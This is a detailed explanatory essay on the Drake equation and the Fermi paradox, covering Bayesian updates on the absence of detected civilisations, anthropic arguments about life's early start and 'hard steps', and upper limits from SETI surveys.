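Down the table, the chance of being alone in the galaxy changes moderately, while the chance of being alone in the observable universe falls almost to zero. It would fall to zero without a tiny $f_l$, because the lowest N that the other six ranges allow is 0.00001, which would mean about 100,000 civilisations in ten billion galaxies.

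The result for the galaxy depends mostly on the median life rate. If the spread is 50 orders of magnitude, lowering the median from one start per planet to $10^{-20}$ raises the result from 52% to 66%, and raising the median to $10^{20}$ lowers the result to 38%. With a median of about 1, the result never exceeds about 55%, however wide the spread, because life begins easily in half of the draws.

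The paper also contains a version of $f_l$ with a much lower median, which gives separate ranges to the rate $\lambda$, the volume V and the time t. With this version, Lumina found that life begins on almost every suitable planet in only 16% of draws, and the chance that N is below 1 rises to 84%. Lumina couldn't tell which version produced each published result. The numbers in the text fit the lognormal version, but one of the graphs looks more like the version with separate ranges.

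### Updating on the silence

None of these percentages take into account that astronomers have found nobody. To include that, the researchers used Bayes' theorem, the rule for revising a probability in the light of evidence. The probability of each value of N is multiplied by the chance of seeing nobody if that value were true, and the results are scaled so that they add up to 1 again:

$$P(N \mid \text{nobody seen}) \propto P(\text{nobody seen} \mid N) \times P(N)$$

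The silence lowers the probability of values of N that would make it unlikely and raises the probability of the others. The size of the change depends on assumptions about what astronomers would have seen at each value of N, and the researchers tried four. The last column below, calculated from the percentages, shows how many times less likely the silence is, on average, when N is at least 1 than when N is below 1.

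| Observation | Chance that N is below 1 | Times less likely if N is at least 1 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| before any observation | 52% | |
| no signal from about 1,000 stars | 53% | 1.04 |
| no civilisation within 59 light-years | 57% | 1.2 |
| no galaxy that a civilisation has visibly re-engineered | 66% | 1.8 |
| no sign that anyone has settled our part of the galaxy | 99.6% | 230 |

The first update is small because the search covered only 1,000 stars. Finding nothing is strong evidence only against galaxies where more than about one star in 1,000 has a civilisation (N above 100 million). Such galaxies make up 1.9% of the draws in Lumina's rebuild, and removing them raises the 52% to 52/98.1, or 53%.

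For the second update, suppose civilisations are scattered at random with an average density of $\rho$ per cubic light-year. The expected number within a distance d is the density times the volume of a sphere, so the chance of finding none there is

$$e^{-\frac{4}{3}\pi d^3 \rho}$$

The paper prints 1 minus this expression, which is the chance of finding at least one. If the expected number within d were 5, the chance of finding none would be 0.7%, but the printed formula gives 99.3%. With the printed formula, finding none within d would count as evidence that the galaxy has many civilisations, and the 52% would fall towards zero. The reported figure instead rose to 57%, so the researchers must have used the right formula in their calculation.

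The third update depends on a survey of other galaxies for civilisations that capture the energy of a whole galaxy. The 66% figure is based on the assumptions that half of all civilisations would want to do this and that 1% of those that try succeed. Lumina points out another error, which is that the formula in the paper doesn't contain N, although a more plausible version appears in a supplement.

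The settlement argument is by far the strongest of the four and depends the most on assumptions about how civilisations behave. A galaxy with even a few long-lived civilisations would probably be full by now if some of them expanded, so the absence of settlers counts heavily against every N above 1. Lumina could not reproduce the shape of the published result for this case, because the paper leaves out many details. The 99.6% is therefore more an illustration of how strong the argument would be than a reliable estimate.

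Over the four cases, the chance that we are alone in the observable universe rises from 38% to between 39% and 85%.

### Why the update falls on life more than on L

The silence could mean that life rarely begins (a low $f_l$) or that civilisations do not last (a low $L$). "Dissolving the Fermi Paradox" found that the silence changes the estimate of $f_l$ far more than the estimate of $L$. The paper presents this as a reply to the worry that an empty sky means our own civilisation will not last.

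The hand calculation shows why. N is below 1 with a probability of 52%, of which 47 percentage points come from draws in which life is rare and 5 from draws in which life begins easily but the other factors, usually including a short L, make N small. If we learned for certain that N is below 1, the chance that the rarity of life is the reason would therefore be about 47/52, or 90%. When life is rare, L keeps almost its whole original range, because a life rate of $10^{-40}$ gives an empty galaxy whether civilisations last a century or a billion years. Learning that N is below 1 would raise the chance that civilisations last less than 10,000 years on average from 25% to about a third.

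This good news also depends on the spread of the life rate. With a spread of five orders of magnitude, life is seldom rare enough to leave the galaxy empty unless L is also short. The same update then raises the chance that L is below 10,000 years from 25% to about 50%. The researchers say the conclusion could change if scientists narrowed the uncertainty about the early steps to less than the uncertainty about L, or if the distributions had unusual shapes.

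It also assumes that the factors are unrelated. Verendel and Häggström (2015), in *Fermi's paradox, extraterrestrial life and the future of humanity*, had already examined the case where they are related. They split the probability that a suitable planet produces a civilisation visible across the universe into three: r, that the planet develops simple life; s, that such life leads to a civilisation like ours; and q, that this civilisation becomes visible everywhere. Since there are around $10^{22}$ suitable planets and we see no such civilisation, r × s × q must be tiny.

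They then asked how discovering simple life on another planet would change our estimate of q. When they treated the three probabilities as independent, the discovery lowered the estimate of q, as Hanson had argued, because it raised the estimate of r and left s and q to explain the silence. This held whether they gave equal probability to every value between 0 and 1 or to every order of magnitude down to $10^{-100}$.

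But perhaps a universe generally favors complexity or generally hinders it. Verendel and Häggström represented this by making r, s and q exactly equal. Discovering simple life then *raised* q, because a larger r meant that the other two were larger as well. The silence itself is terrible news under this assumption, because if the three are equal and their product is below about $10^{-22}$, then q is below one in 20 million. Verendel and Häggström consider this case a bit too extreme to be a good choice, and they warn that all such conclusions are highly tentative because there are too few data to outweigh the starting assumptions.

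Correlation matters much less for the 52% chance that N is below 1. That chance would still be about 47% if all the other factors rose and fell in perfect step with the life rate, because one factor, with a spread of 50 orders of magnitude, dominates the result however the other six behave. But a strong correlation between $f_l$ and L would undo the argument that an empty galaxy is weak evidence of how long civilisations last.

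### Is the range for life reasonable?

Most critics of the paper focus on $f_l$. Lumina is broadly favourable but calls the paper's range for $f_l$ implausibly large, and tried milder ones. Fixing $f_l$ at 16% gave a 17% chance that N is below 1. Using a distribution concentrated near 0, with a mean of 9%, gave a 23% chance. Lumina concluded that the chance of being alone in the galaxy remains significant even without the extreme range.

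Lumina also imagined that astronomers had found microbes on Saturn's moon Titan. That discovery would cut the chance that N is below 1 from 48% to 6.6% in one of the paper's versions and from 84% to 6.6% in the other. Lumina considers this a flaw, because one discovery turns such wide uncertainty into near-certainty that life begins everywhere. But if life had started separately on two bodies around the same star, it would be very hard to believe that it starts on only one planet in $10^{20}$. The assumption that the microbes started separately is more doubtful, because meteorites can carry material between worlds.

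The critic who checked the published estimates also tested a different range for $f_l$. The researchers gave the other factors log-uniform ranges based on the literature, but they used a special model for $f_l$ and hardly justified its spread. When the critic gave $f_l$ a log-uniform range taken from published estimates and kept everything else the same, the chance that N is below 1 in the galaxy stayed at about 50%, but the chance that we are alone in the universe fell to 0.004%. The critic's preferred model puts $f_l$ between 0.01 and 1, partly because life appeared early on Earth, and counts habitable moons as well as planets. It gives a 6% chance that N is below 1 in the galaxy and practically no chance that we are alone in the universe.

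The same critic argues that the method itself is biased towards finding an empty galaxy. Four of the factors are fractions, which can't be higher than 1 but can be arbitrarily small, so any new source of uncertainty can only extend the range downwards. Even discovering that life might begin in some unfamiliar way would count as more uncertainty and so make life look rarer.

Because $f_l$ is a fraction, the limit at 1 is not a fault in the method, and somebody who is more uncertain about $f_l$ should take very small values more seriously. But the point about unfamiliar kinds of life is a good one. The rates of different routes to life add together, so a new route can only raise the total. Suppose there were two routes, each as uncertain as the researchers' single one. Life would be rare only if both were rare, so the 52% would fall to about 30%, and the 39% for the universe to about 15%. These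 lower figures assume that the uncertainties about the two routes are independent, but both may depend on the same unsolved chemistry.

The researchers defend the wide range by noting that the rate depends strongly on the length of the first self-copying molecule, which nobody knows. I find this a convincing reason not to exclude very small rates, but it doesn't establish how much probability to assign them. A spread of 50 and a spread of 5 both allow them.

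### Lifetimes too long for a steady state

The researchers capped L at 10 billion years, about the age of the galaxy, because the galaxy could not yet be in a steady state if civilisations lasted longer. But the equation starts to fail before L reaches that limit.

The error mainly affects the mean of N. About 90% of the mean of a log-uniform L comes from its top order of magnitude, lifetimes between one and ten billion years. If civilisations began to appear five billion years ago and each had a constant yearly risk of ending, correcting the draws in that range would cut the mean of N by about a third, from 27 million to about 18 million. The chance that N is below 1 would barely change, because the correction is less than a factor of 3, and N in those draws is usually either enormous or, if life is rare, far below 1.

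### Did anyone need telling?

Slate Star Codex declared the Fermi paradox "done, solved, kaput" after reading the paper, and wondered why nobody had thought of the argument before. Others thought the argument was already familiar, since *Rare Earth* had argued that intelligent life is rare and anyone could see from the start that some of the factors might be tiny.

Readers argued about this in the comments on the LessWrong post *dissolving the fermi paradox and what reflection it provides*. One commenter doubted that anyone had ever confused a large expected number with a high probability. He said most people had reacted sensibly to Hart's paper by admitting that they might have been wrong about the chance of life. He also defended sensitivity analysis, which varies the inputs to see how the answer changes, as a reasonable alternative to probability distributions.

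Sensitivity analysis works if it varies the right factor by enough. But Sagan, in *Cosmos*, and Westby and Conselice varied other quantities and kept $f_l$ fixed, so neither calculation could show that the galaxy might well be empty because life is rare. The paper's argument was simple, and many people probably knew it in some form, but the best-known estimates had not taken it into account.

### Is 52% any firmer than the old estimates?

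The 52% is no more reliable as a description of the Milky Way than Sagan's 10 million or Westby and Conselice's 36. It comes from ranges that three people chose, and the most important range is not based on any measurement. Reasonable changes to the model have produced 6%, 17%, 23%, 30%, 48% and 84%.

But the case against the Fermi paradox doesn't depend on the exact figure. The paradox arises only if we are almost certain, before looking, that the galaxy holds many civilisations, and none of these versions supports that. The lowest figure, the critic's, is a 6% chance that N is below 1. If the absence of settlers is 230 times less likely when N is at least 1, as in the researchers' own calculation, the odds that N is below 1 rise from 6:94 to 1,380:94, a probability of about 94%. So even someone who started out fairly optimistic should conclude that we are probably alone in the galaxy, provided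 they accept the settlement argument.

Someone who instead starts from the toy model's point estimates gives an empty galaxy a chance of 3.7 × 10⁻⁴⁴. The same evidence raises that chance only to about 10⁻⁴¹, so they remain almost certain that the galaxy is inhabited and still need a special explanation for the silence.

The different versions agree much less about the rest of the universe. The chance that we are alone in it, before taking into account that we have detected no other civilizations, ranges from practically zero to 38% or more. The figure depends almost entirely on how much probability one gives to life beginning on fewer than one suitable planet in ten trillion.

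## What does our own existence tell us about the unknown factors?

Our existence proves that none of the factors is zero, but it tells us little about how large they are, because we could only have found ourselves on a planet where life began and intelligence evolved. Life's early start on Earth is better evidence. It favours the view that life begins easily, by odds of about 3 to 1, or 9 to 1 if some disputed traces of early life are real. But someone who starts out thinking that life is extremely rare can accept those odds and still think so.

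### Carter's argument

In 1983 the physicist Brandon Carter applied Bayes' theorem to the fact that we find life on Earth. Suppose that life is either "easy", so that it begins on nearly every Earth-like planet, or "hard", so that it begins on very few. Then

$$P(\text{easy} \mid \text{life}) = \frac{P(\text{life} \mid \text{easy})\,P(\text{easy})}{P(\text{life} \mid \text{easy})\,P(\text{easy}) + P(\text{life} \mid \text{hard})\,P(\text{hard})}$$

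Observers always find life on their own planet, whether it is easy or hard for life to arise, since otherwise they would not be there to look. Carter therefore set both P(life | easy) and P(life | hard) to 1. Bayes' theorem then gives P(easy | life) = P(easy), so someone who gave "easy" a 30% chance before considering our existence should still give it 30% afterward.

Observing our own existence involves a selection effect. Cowie (2025), in *Optimism in the Search for Extraterrestrial Life?*, compares this to drawing a marble that turns red when you touch it. You will always see a red marble, so you learn nothing about how many marbles in the bag are red.

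The same effect limits the principle of mediocrity, the assumption that Earth is a typical planet, on which Westby and Conselice based their estimate of 36 civilisations. Kipping and Lewis point out that someone who knew only the Earth might have concluded that most planets have liquid water on their surfaces, but no other planet in the Solar System does today. Earth is a misleading example because we probably could not exist without that water. By contrast, someone who guessed from our Solar System that planets like Neptune are common would have been right. Neptune has had no significant influence on the Earth's development, so our existence did not depend on its being here. We can assume that our surroundings are typical only in features that our existence did not depend on, and it obviously depended on life and intelligence.

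Cowie adds that, even without the selection effect, the assumption would support conclusions nobody accepts, such as that most planets have shoelaces because the Earth does.

### Whitmire's reply

Daniel Whitmire of the University of Arkansas thinks that Carter made a mistake that philosophers call the problem of old evidence. If we already know that something happened, it is tempting to give it a probability of 1 under every hypothesis, but then we could never learn anything from it. Whitmire (2022), in *Abiogenesis* (the word means the origin of life from non-living matter), illustrates this with a coin that has landed heads three times. Suppose that the coin was equally likely to be fair or to have heads on both sides. The three heads have already happened, but we should still use the chances from before the tosses, which are 1/8 for a fair coin and 1 for a two-headed one:

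$$P(\text{fair} \mid \text{3 heads}) = \frac{\frac{1}{8} \times \frac{1}{2}}{\frac{1}{8} \times \frac{1}{2} + 1 \times \frac{1}{2}} = \frac{1}{9}$$

Whitmire treats life in the same way. Before life began, the Earth was one lifeless planet among many, and its chance of producing life was higher if life starts easily. Finding life here therefore favours the view that it does.

Whitmire (2025), in *The Abiogenesis Timescale*, puts a number on this. The time that life typically needs to begin depends on chemistry, and the time that a planet stays habitable depends mostly on its star, so there is no reason for the two to be similar. As a check, he compared about 3,000 radioactive half-lives with the length of a year, and only 38 of them (1.3%) were within a factor of ten of it. He concludes that life typically needs either far less time than a planet has or far more. If it needs far more, the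 chance that it begins at all is below 1/10. With equal prior probabilities, the chance that life is easy is then more than 1/(1 + 0.1), or 91%. (This corrects his earlier paper, which had used the comparison of timescales to set the prior probabilities and found that life was almost certain to be easy.)

Whitmire is right that old evidence can count, but Carter's argument doesn't depend on the evidence being old. It depends on the fact that we could not have observed our own planet without life. Someone who tosses a coin can see it land tails, but a planet without life has nobody on it to notice that life is absent.

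Changing the coin example to include this feature shows where the two sides disagree. Suppose 1,000 people are asleep in separate rooms. An experimenter tosses a coin three times in each room and wakes the sleeper only if it lands heads every time. Either all the coins are fair and about 125 people wake, or all are two-headed and everyone wakes. You wake up. If your evidence is that *somebody* woke, which was practically certain either way, the chance that the coins are fair stays at 50%. If your evidence is that *you* woke, the chance falls to 1/9.

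Carter's calculation treats life on Earth as evidence only that observers exist somewhere, while Whitmire's treats it as evidence that we in particular exist. Philosophers disagree about which is right. The idea that your own existence favours hypotheses with more observers is called the self-indication assumption. Whitmire mentions it as a possible extra argument and calls it controversial, but his main calculation seems to need something like it. Surprisingly, if "hard" means that life begins on one planet in a million, his method gives odds of a million to 1 in favour of "easy" before anyone has examined a second planet.

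His closest analogy doesn't settle the matter either. Suppose that half of all couples use contraception, and that the chance of conceiving in a year is 1% for them and 85% for the rest. Then there is a 99% chance that your parents did not use it. This is correct because both kinds of couple exist and most people come from one kind. Easy and hard life are instead competing hypotheses about chemistry, and only one of them is true of the Earth-like planets that exist. The 91% therefore depends on an unsettled philosophical question that the coin example doesn't address.

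### A lower limit on the number of civilisations

Carter's argument fails if life is so rare that we would expect no observers anywhere. With only three rooms and fair coins, the chance that anybody wakes is 33%, so somebody waking is evidence against fair coins.

In *Implications of the Pessimistic Lower Limit on the Drake Equation*, Baak and Snoek use this kind of reasoning to set a minimum for the number of civilisations. Let n be the expected number in the observable universe at one time. The chance that at least one exists is $1 - e^{-n}$, and they look for the value of n that makes this 5%:

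$$1 - e^{-n} = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad n = -\ln 0.95 \approx 0.051$$

If n were below 0.051, the chance that any civilisation exists would be less than 1 in 20, so they exclude lower values at 95% confidence. This does not mean that n has a 95% chance of being above 0.051, since that probability would depend on the prior. The observable universe has about 70 billion times as many stars as the Milky Way, so the limit for our galaxy is N > 8 × 10⁻¹³.

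They then applied the limit to their rebuilt version of the model from "Dissolving the Fermi Paradox":

| Chance of fewer than one civilisation | Before the limit | After the limit |
| --- | --- | --- |
| in the Milky Way | 48% | 32% |
| in the observable universe | 26% | 2.4% |

The change comes entirely from discarding part of the prior range. Judging from the figures, about 24% of the draws were below the limit, including nearly all of the 26% with fewer than one civilisation in the observable universe. About 2 percentage points of that 26% are left among the remaining 76% of draws, which gives the 2.4%.

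The cut is also abrupt, ruling out an n of 0.050 but leaving an n of 0.052 as plausible as before. Applying Bayes' theorem would instead multiply the probability of each value by $1 - e^{-n}$, reducing the 2.4% to below 1%.

Baak and Snoek say their result depends on accepting Whitmire's argument, but a weaker assumption is enough. They use the chance that a civilisation exists *somewhere*, which is the description that suits Carter's argument. If they had used the chance that one particular planet has a civilisation, the same 5% rule would exclude any chance below 1 in 20. A galaxy with 10 billion Earth-like planets would then have at least 500 million civilisations.

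The ambiguity also affects their estimate that there is a 42% chance of other civilisations in the observable universe if n is 1. The 42% applies if we know only that at least one civilisation exists somewhere. If we know that one exists on Earth, and civilisations are independent, the chance of others is $1 - e^{-1}$, or 63%. Both figures depend on their choice of n = 1 as a baseline. At the limit of 0.051, their method gives 2.5%.

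A more serious problem is that the universe seems to be much larger than the part we can observe. Kipping and Lewis point out that most regions the size of ours could be empty, since we would have to live in one that is not. If the whole universe were a million times larger than the observable part, the same reasoning would require only 0.051 civilisations in total, or about 0.00000005 in our part. In an infinite universe there would be no lower limit. Whitmire cites a 2020 paper by Tomonori Totani as an example of the view that life begins less than once in the history of an observable universe. Such a low rate is compatible with our existence if the universe is large enough.

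Our existence also cannot set a minimum for $f_l$ by itself. According to Baak and Snoek, Amedeo Balbi and Manasvi Lingam tried in 2023 to find a lower limit for the chance that life begins on an Earth-like planet, and found that the limit depended strongly on the prior and on the number of such planets in the galaxy. Observers need life to begin on only one planet, so the relevant quantity is the chance multiplied by the number of planets. For the expected number of planets where life begins to be 0.051, the chance must be about 5 in a trillion if there are 10 billion Earth-like planets, but about 5 in 10,000 if there are only 100.

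### Life's early start

Rocks in Western Australia contain undisputed microfossils 3.465 billion years old. Carbon in a 4.1-billion-year-old crystal may also be a trace of life, but scientists dispute this. The Earth already had oceans 4.4 billion years ago, so life began within the first 940 million years of suitable conditions, and perhaps within 300 million.

Cowie compares life's early start on Earth to winning a lottery with an unknown number of tickets. If you win in the first week, there were probably few tickets. But humans evolved nearly four billion years after life began. If intelligence usually takes that long, anyone who asks about the origin of life lives on a planet where it happened early. Inferring from the early start that life begins easily would then be a mistake like that of Cowie's surveyor, who visits Millionaire's Row, finds that all the residents have won the lottery,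 and concludes that it is easy to win.

Spiegel and Turner (2011), in *Bayesian analysis of the astrobiological implications of life's early emergence on Earth*, worked out how much evidence remains after allowing for this. They assumed that life starts at random at a constant rate. If the rate is very high, life is practically certain to start early. If it is very low, and life nevertheless started in time for us to evolve, it could equally well have started at any point in the time available. The chance that it started as early as it did is then the time it took divided by the time available. The odds in favour of a high rate are therefore the time available divided by the time taken:

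| Case | Time life took | Time available | Odds for a high rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| conservative | 800 million years | 900 million years | 1.1 to 1 |
| optimistic | 200 million years | 3 billion years | 15 to 1 |
| hypothetical | 10 million years | 3 billion years | 300 to 1 |

No direct evidence supports the hypothetical case, and even in the optimistic case the conclusion depends on the prior. With a log-uniform prior from 0.001 to 1,000 starts per billion years, there is still a 12% chance that the rate is below one start per billion years. Extending the prior down to 10⁻²², or roughly one origin of life in the observable universe, raises this chance to about 40%.

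Kipping (2020), in *An Objective Bayesian Analysis of Life's Early Start and Our Late Arrival*, improved on this by treating the speed at which intelligence evolves as unknown too. Let T be the time for which the Earth can support intelligent life, about 5.3 billion years including the next 900 million. Let t be the longest that life could have taken to begin. Suppose that intelligence is slow to evolve. If life begins almost at once, intelligence is equally likely to appear at any time in the window, and the chance that it appears within a given stretch of length t is t/T. If life is slow to begin as well, the chance of getting both dates about right is 2t²/T². Dividing one by the other gives

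$$\text{odds for a rapid start} = \frac{T}{2t}$$

The microfossils give odds of about 2.8 to 1, and the disputed carbon gives 8.7 to 1. These are minimum odds, because they rise if intelligence evolves faster.

The final probability depends on the prior, although the odds do not. Someone who starts at 50% ends at 74% with the microfossil evidence or 90% with the carbon evidence, while someone who starts at 1% ends at 3% or 8%.

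Kipping also found odds of 3 to 2 that intelligence would rarely evolve again if the Earth's history were repeated, which is hardly evidence. He warns that all these results apply to the Earth and not necessarily to other planets. Spiegel and Turner give a reason for this caution, which is that if the rate at which life begins varies between planets, observers are more likely to find themselves on one where it is high.

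Under Kipping's formula, the odds in favor of life starting quickly rather than slowly would pass 10 to 1, a common threshold for strong evidence, if life on Earth began within about 265 million years of suitable conditions. *Strong Evidence That Abiogenesis Is a Rapid Process on Earth Analogs* (2025) argues that the evidence is now strong. A second, independent origin of life, on Mars for example, would be better evidence because, as Spiegel and Turner point out, our existence does not require life there as it does on Earth.

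### Hard steps to intelligence

Carter's 1983 paper also argues that intelligence typically takes far longer to evolve than the Sun's lifetime of 10 billion years. We appeared when the Earth was about 5 billion years old, roughly halfway through the Sun's life. Carter saw no reason for the speed of evolution to match the lifetime of a star, and if intelligence typically took far less than 10 billion years, we would probably have appeared much earlier. He concluded that most planets never produce intelligence, and those that do tend to produce it late.

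Carter (2007), in *Five or six step scenario for evolution?*, attributes this to "hard steps", which are necessary events that are unlikely to happen in the time available. Rolling two sixes in a row, for example, is easy in hundreds of throws but hard in a dozen. The chance that one hard step has happened by time t is proportional to t, so the chance that n of them have happened is proportional to tⁿ. On the rare planets where all n happen before the window closes, the last one happens on average after a fraction

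$$\frac{n}{n+1}$$

of the window, and the steps are evenly spaced on average. With the original figures, we arrived halfway through, which fits one hard step. But the Sun is getting brighter, and Carter cites estimates that the Earth will stay suitable for only about another billion years. That puts our arrival about five-sixths of the way through, which fits five hard steps. Given the uncertainties, he puts the number between four and eight. His candidates include the origin of life, complex cells, sexual reproduction and animals.

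Even if Carter is right, the dates of the steps cannot show how unlikely intelligence is. If each of five steps typically takes ten times as long as the window, about one planet in 12 million completes them. If each takes 1,000 times as long, about one in 10¹⁷ does. The average dates on the successful planets are the same in both cases, because the difficulty of the steps cancels out. The model therefore implies that $f_l \times f_i$ is small without giving it a value.

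The argument also depends on evolution being unrelated to the Sun. *Galactic Punctuated Equilibrium* (2009) repeats an objection by the astrophysicist Mario Livio that some processes link the two, such as the build-up of oxygen in a planet's atmosphere.

Mills, Macalady and colleagues developed this into an alternative with no hard steps in *A reassessment of the "hard-steps" model for the evolution of intelligent life* (2024). They estimate that people need at least 53% of today's oxygen level, which the atmosphere reached reliably only about 400 million years ago. Animals and complex cells also need some oxygen, and the atmosphere had almost none for the first half of Earth's history. Perhaps each step happened fairly soon after conditions allowed it. If the window for humans opened 400 million years ago and closes in a billion years, we arrived 29% of the way through, and our timing doesn't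 require any hard steps.

They also question whether the steps are as rare as they look. People often treat an event that happened only once in the Earth's history as improbable, but there are other explanations:

- **Lost lineages.** Plants descend from a cell that took in a photosynthetic bacterium more than a billion years ago, an event that biologists long thought was unique. Then they found that an amoeba called *Paulinella* had done something similar about 100 million years ago. Only three photosynthetic species of it are known. If they had lived and died out in the distant past, we would probably never have known about them.
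- **Occupied niches.** The first organisms to evolve a new ability may leave no room for later ones. Living things also filled the atmosphere with oxygen, which may have made it impossible for life to begin again.

This is a reasonable alternative, and Mills and colleagues don't claim to have disproved hard steps. The disagreement is mostly about oxygen. They cite models in which oxygen eventually rises to modern levels once photosynthesis produces it. Carter had already answered that living things caused the rise, so the rise could itself be the result of a hard step. Mills and colleagues concede that they don't know whether other planets would follow the same course. Telescopes could help to find out, because if Mills and colleagues are right, old Earth-like planets should commonly have oxygen.

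### Near zero or near one

Our own history provides such weak evidence that much depends on the prior. The model of random starts suggested that life begins on nearly all suitable planets or on almost none, and Kipping and Lewis expect the same on more general grounds. They borrow the physicist Edwin Jaynes's example of dropping an unknown chemical into many beakers of water. We would expect it to dissolve in nearly all of them or in almost none. It would dissolve in half only if the small differences between the beakers were just enough to determine the result.

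They reach the same conclusion from their formula for the fraction of occupied places, F = r/(1 + r), where r is the birth rate divided by the death rate. If r has a log-uniform distribution, the probability density of F is proportional to

$$\frac{1}{F(1-F)}$$

which is very high near 0 and near 1. For example, if r can be anything from one in a million to a million, the chance that F is between 0.1 and 0.9 is only 16%.

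The strength of this preference depends on the prior. In 2020 Kipping used a milder one, proportional to the square root of that expression, which gives a 59% chance that F is between 0.1 and 0.9. The beakers are also more alike than planets are. Nature does produce middling fractions when conditions vary widely. For example, about 45% of Sun-like stars have a companion star. Kipping and Lewis answer that there is no particular reason to expect even a wide range of conditions to include the point where the outcome changes. This argument is fair when we know nothing about the process, but it is weaker for $f_i$ and $f_c$, which may depend on many conditions that differ between planets.

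For life, Kipping and Lewis regard both extremes as compatible with what we know. For civilisations, they rule out a nearly full galaxy, because we see no sign of one and the Earth had no technology for almost all of its history. Hopeful searchers therefore need F to be well above one in 10,000 but not close to 1. The lower limit arises because surveys have covered only 1,000 to 10,000 stars. Kipping and Lewis call this a fine-tuning problem. The width of the hopeful range depends on how small r could be. If r is log-uniform between 10⁻¹⁰ and 1, it has a 40% chance of being above one in 10,000. If it could be as low as 10⁻³⁰, the chance is 13%. Nobody knows where the lower end should be.

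## What can be learned without knowing every factor?

Even with several factors unknown, we can use the equation to work out which combinations of values are possible. We can calculate from the number of planets how unlikely a technological species must be for ours to be the only one ever. Failed searches limit how common powerful transmitters can be, and the absence of visitors counts against a galaxy full of old, expanding civilisations. Most of these limits are loose. The equation also helps us choose research by showing which discovery would narrow the range for N the most.

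### Running the equation backwards

Frank and Sullivan (2015), in *A New Empirical Constraint on the Prevalence of Technological Species*, asked whether any other technological species has ever existed, instead of how many exist now. This removes L, because a species counts whether it lasted a century or a billion years. They also replaced the star formation rate with the total number of stars, $N_*$. The number of technological species that have ever evolved is then

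$$A = (N_* \times f_p \times n_p) \times (f_l \times f_i \times f_t)$$

where $n_p$ is the number of planets in the habitable zone for each star that has planets, and $f_t$ is the fraction of intelligent species that develop technology. The first bracket is the number of habitable-zone planets. For the observable universe they took 2 × 10²² stars, an $f_p$ of 1 and an $n_p$ of 0.2, which gives 4 × 10²¹ planets. The second bracket, which they call $f_{bt}$, is the chance that one such planet ever produces a technological species. Dividing a chosen value of A by the number of planets gives the $f_{bt}$ that would produce it.

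Frank and Sullivan's best-known threshold is 2.5 × 10⁻²⁴, for the whole observable universe. It uses a cut-off of A = 0.01, meaning that history would have to run 100 times to produce one technological species. Their threshold for the Milky Way, with 60 billion planets, is 1.7 × 10⁻¹¹, or one in 60 billion, but this uses a different cut-off, A = 1. The paper's table uses A = 1 throughout and gives 2.5 × 10⁻²² for the universe.

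The choice matters because A is also the expected number of *other* species, since leaving out the Earth removes only one planet from billions. If planets are independent, the chance of at least one other is $1 - e^{-A}$:

| A | Chance of another species, ever | $f_{bt}$ for the Milky Way | $f_{bt}$ for the observable universe |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.01 | 1% | 1.7 × 10⁻¹³ | 2.5 × 10⁻²⁴ |
| 1 | 63% | 1.7 × 10⁻¹¹ | 2.5 × 10⁻²² |
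| 3 | 95% | 5 × 10⁻¹¹ | 7.5 × 10⁻²² |

The abstract claims that humanity is not the only case as long as $f_{bt}$ is larger than about 10⁻²⁴. That is too strong. Just above that value, the chance of another species is still around 1%, and being 95% sure of one takes an $f_{bt}$ about 300 times higher than the published threshold. (In *Implications of the Pessimistic Lower Limit on the Drake Equation*, Baak and Snoek turn the same threshold into a lower limit on $f_{bt}$, but only by using our own existence as evidence.)

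A bigger mistake is to treat the threshold as evidence that others have existed, because it comes entirely from counting planets, and the count contains no information about how often a planet produces a technological species. A value of $f_{bt}$ below 10⁻²² may seem too pessimistic, but the count can't rule it out. Similarly, if a lottery has sold 4 × 10²¹ tickets, we can't tell whether anyone else has won until we know the odds for each ticket.

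Very small values of $f_{bt}$ are also plausible, because the first self-copying molecule may have been extremely improbable. *Dissolving the Fermi Paradox* models the life rate with a typical error of 50 orders of magnitude, which gives about a 35% chance that $f_{bt}$ is below 2.5 × 10⁻²². With a typical error of five orders of magnitude, the chance is about one in 10,000. Frank and Sullivan's calculation doesn't determine which spread is right.

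The astronomy behind their threshold, at least, is reliable. If the number of rocky planets in the habitable zone is anywhere from 0.05 to 1.5 per star, the threshold rises at most fourfold or falls at most 7.5-fold. The threshold also shows how different it is to ask whether other technological species have ever evolved anywhere than to ask whether any exist now and nearby. With an $f_{bt}$ of 10⁻¹⁵, about four million technological species would have evolved in the observable universe, but the chance that another had ever evolved in the Milky Way would be 0.006%.

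### What failed searches rule out

Suppose that a fraction f of stars have a transmitter that we could detect. The chance of finding none among n stars is $(1-f)^n$. Setting this to 5% gives the highest f that is still compatible with the search at 95% confidence:

$$f = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

The rule of three gives an upper limit on how common something is when a search finds none of it. *Simulating the Stellar Bycatch* (2025) derives the rule from the Poisson distribution, in which the chance of no detections when three are expected is $e^{-3}$, or about 5%. If a search of 1,000 stars finds no civilisation, we can be about 95% confident that fewer than about 0.3% of stars have a detectable one. In a galaxy of 300 billion stars, that limit still allows up to about 900 million.

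Searches have since covered many more stars. In *Results of ten years of UCLA SETI searches*, Margot (2026) reports on 70,857 stars that passed through the beam of the Green Bank Telescope. His team detected about 100 million candidate signals and traced every one to human technology. He concludes that fewer than 6.3 in 100,000 stars within 20,000 light-years have a transmitter that the search could detect. If that limit held for the whole galaxy, up to 19 million stars could have such a transmitter.

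The words "that the search could detect" exclude a great deal. The transmitter must send a signal of very narrow bandwidth, and it must appear at least as bright as one radiating 5 × 10¹⁶ watts equally in all directions. That is about 2,300 times as powerful as the Arecibo planetary radar was in its beam. It must also point at the Earth all the time. Margot's full formula divides the limit by the fraction of time that it does, and by the share of real signals that the software catches:

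$$f = \frac{1 - 0.05^{1/n}}{\text{software efficiency} \times \text{fraction of time aimed at us}}$$

If transmitters point at us 1% of the time, the limit is 100 times weaker and the galaxy could have 1.9 billion of them. The limit also depends on the software used to find signals. Margot's team added 10,000 artificial signals to their data, and their program found 94% of them. Their imitation of a widely used method, which averages the data over time, found only 5.7% of the signals whose frequency drifted fastest. A signal's frequency can drift this way when its transmitter is on an accelerating planet. For such signals, a survey using that method would have a limit about 18 times weaker than its number of stars suggests.

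A telescope aimed at one star also picks up many others behind it, and *Simulating the Stellar Bycatch* estimates how many. Its total is about 301,000 stars out to roughly 8,000 light-years, which by the rule of three puts the upper limit near one star in 100,000. This limit again applies only to transmitters of about 5 × 10¹⁶ watts or more that are nearly always on.

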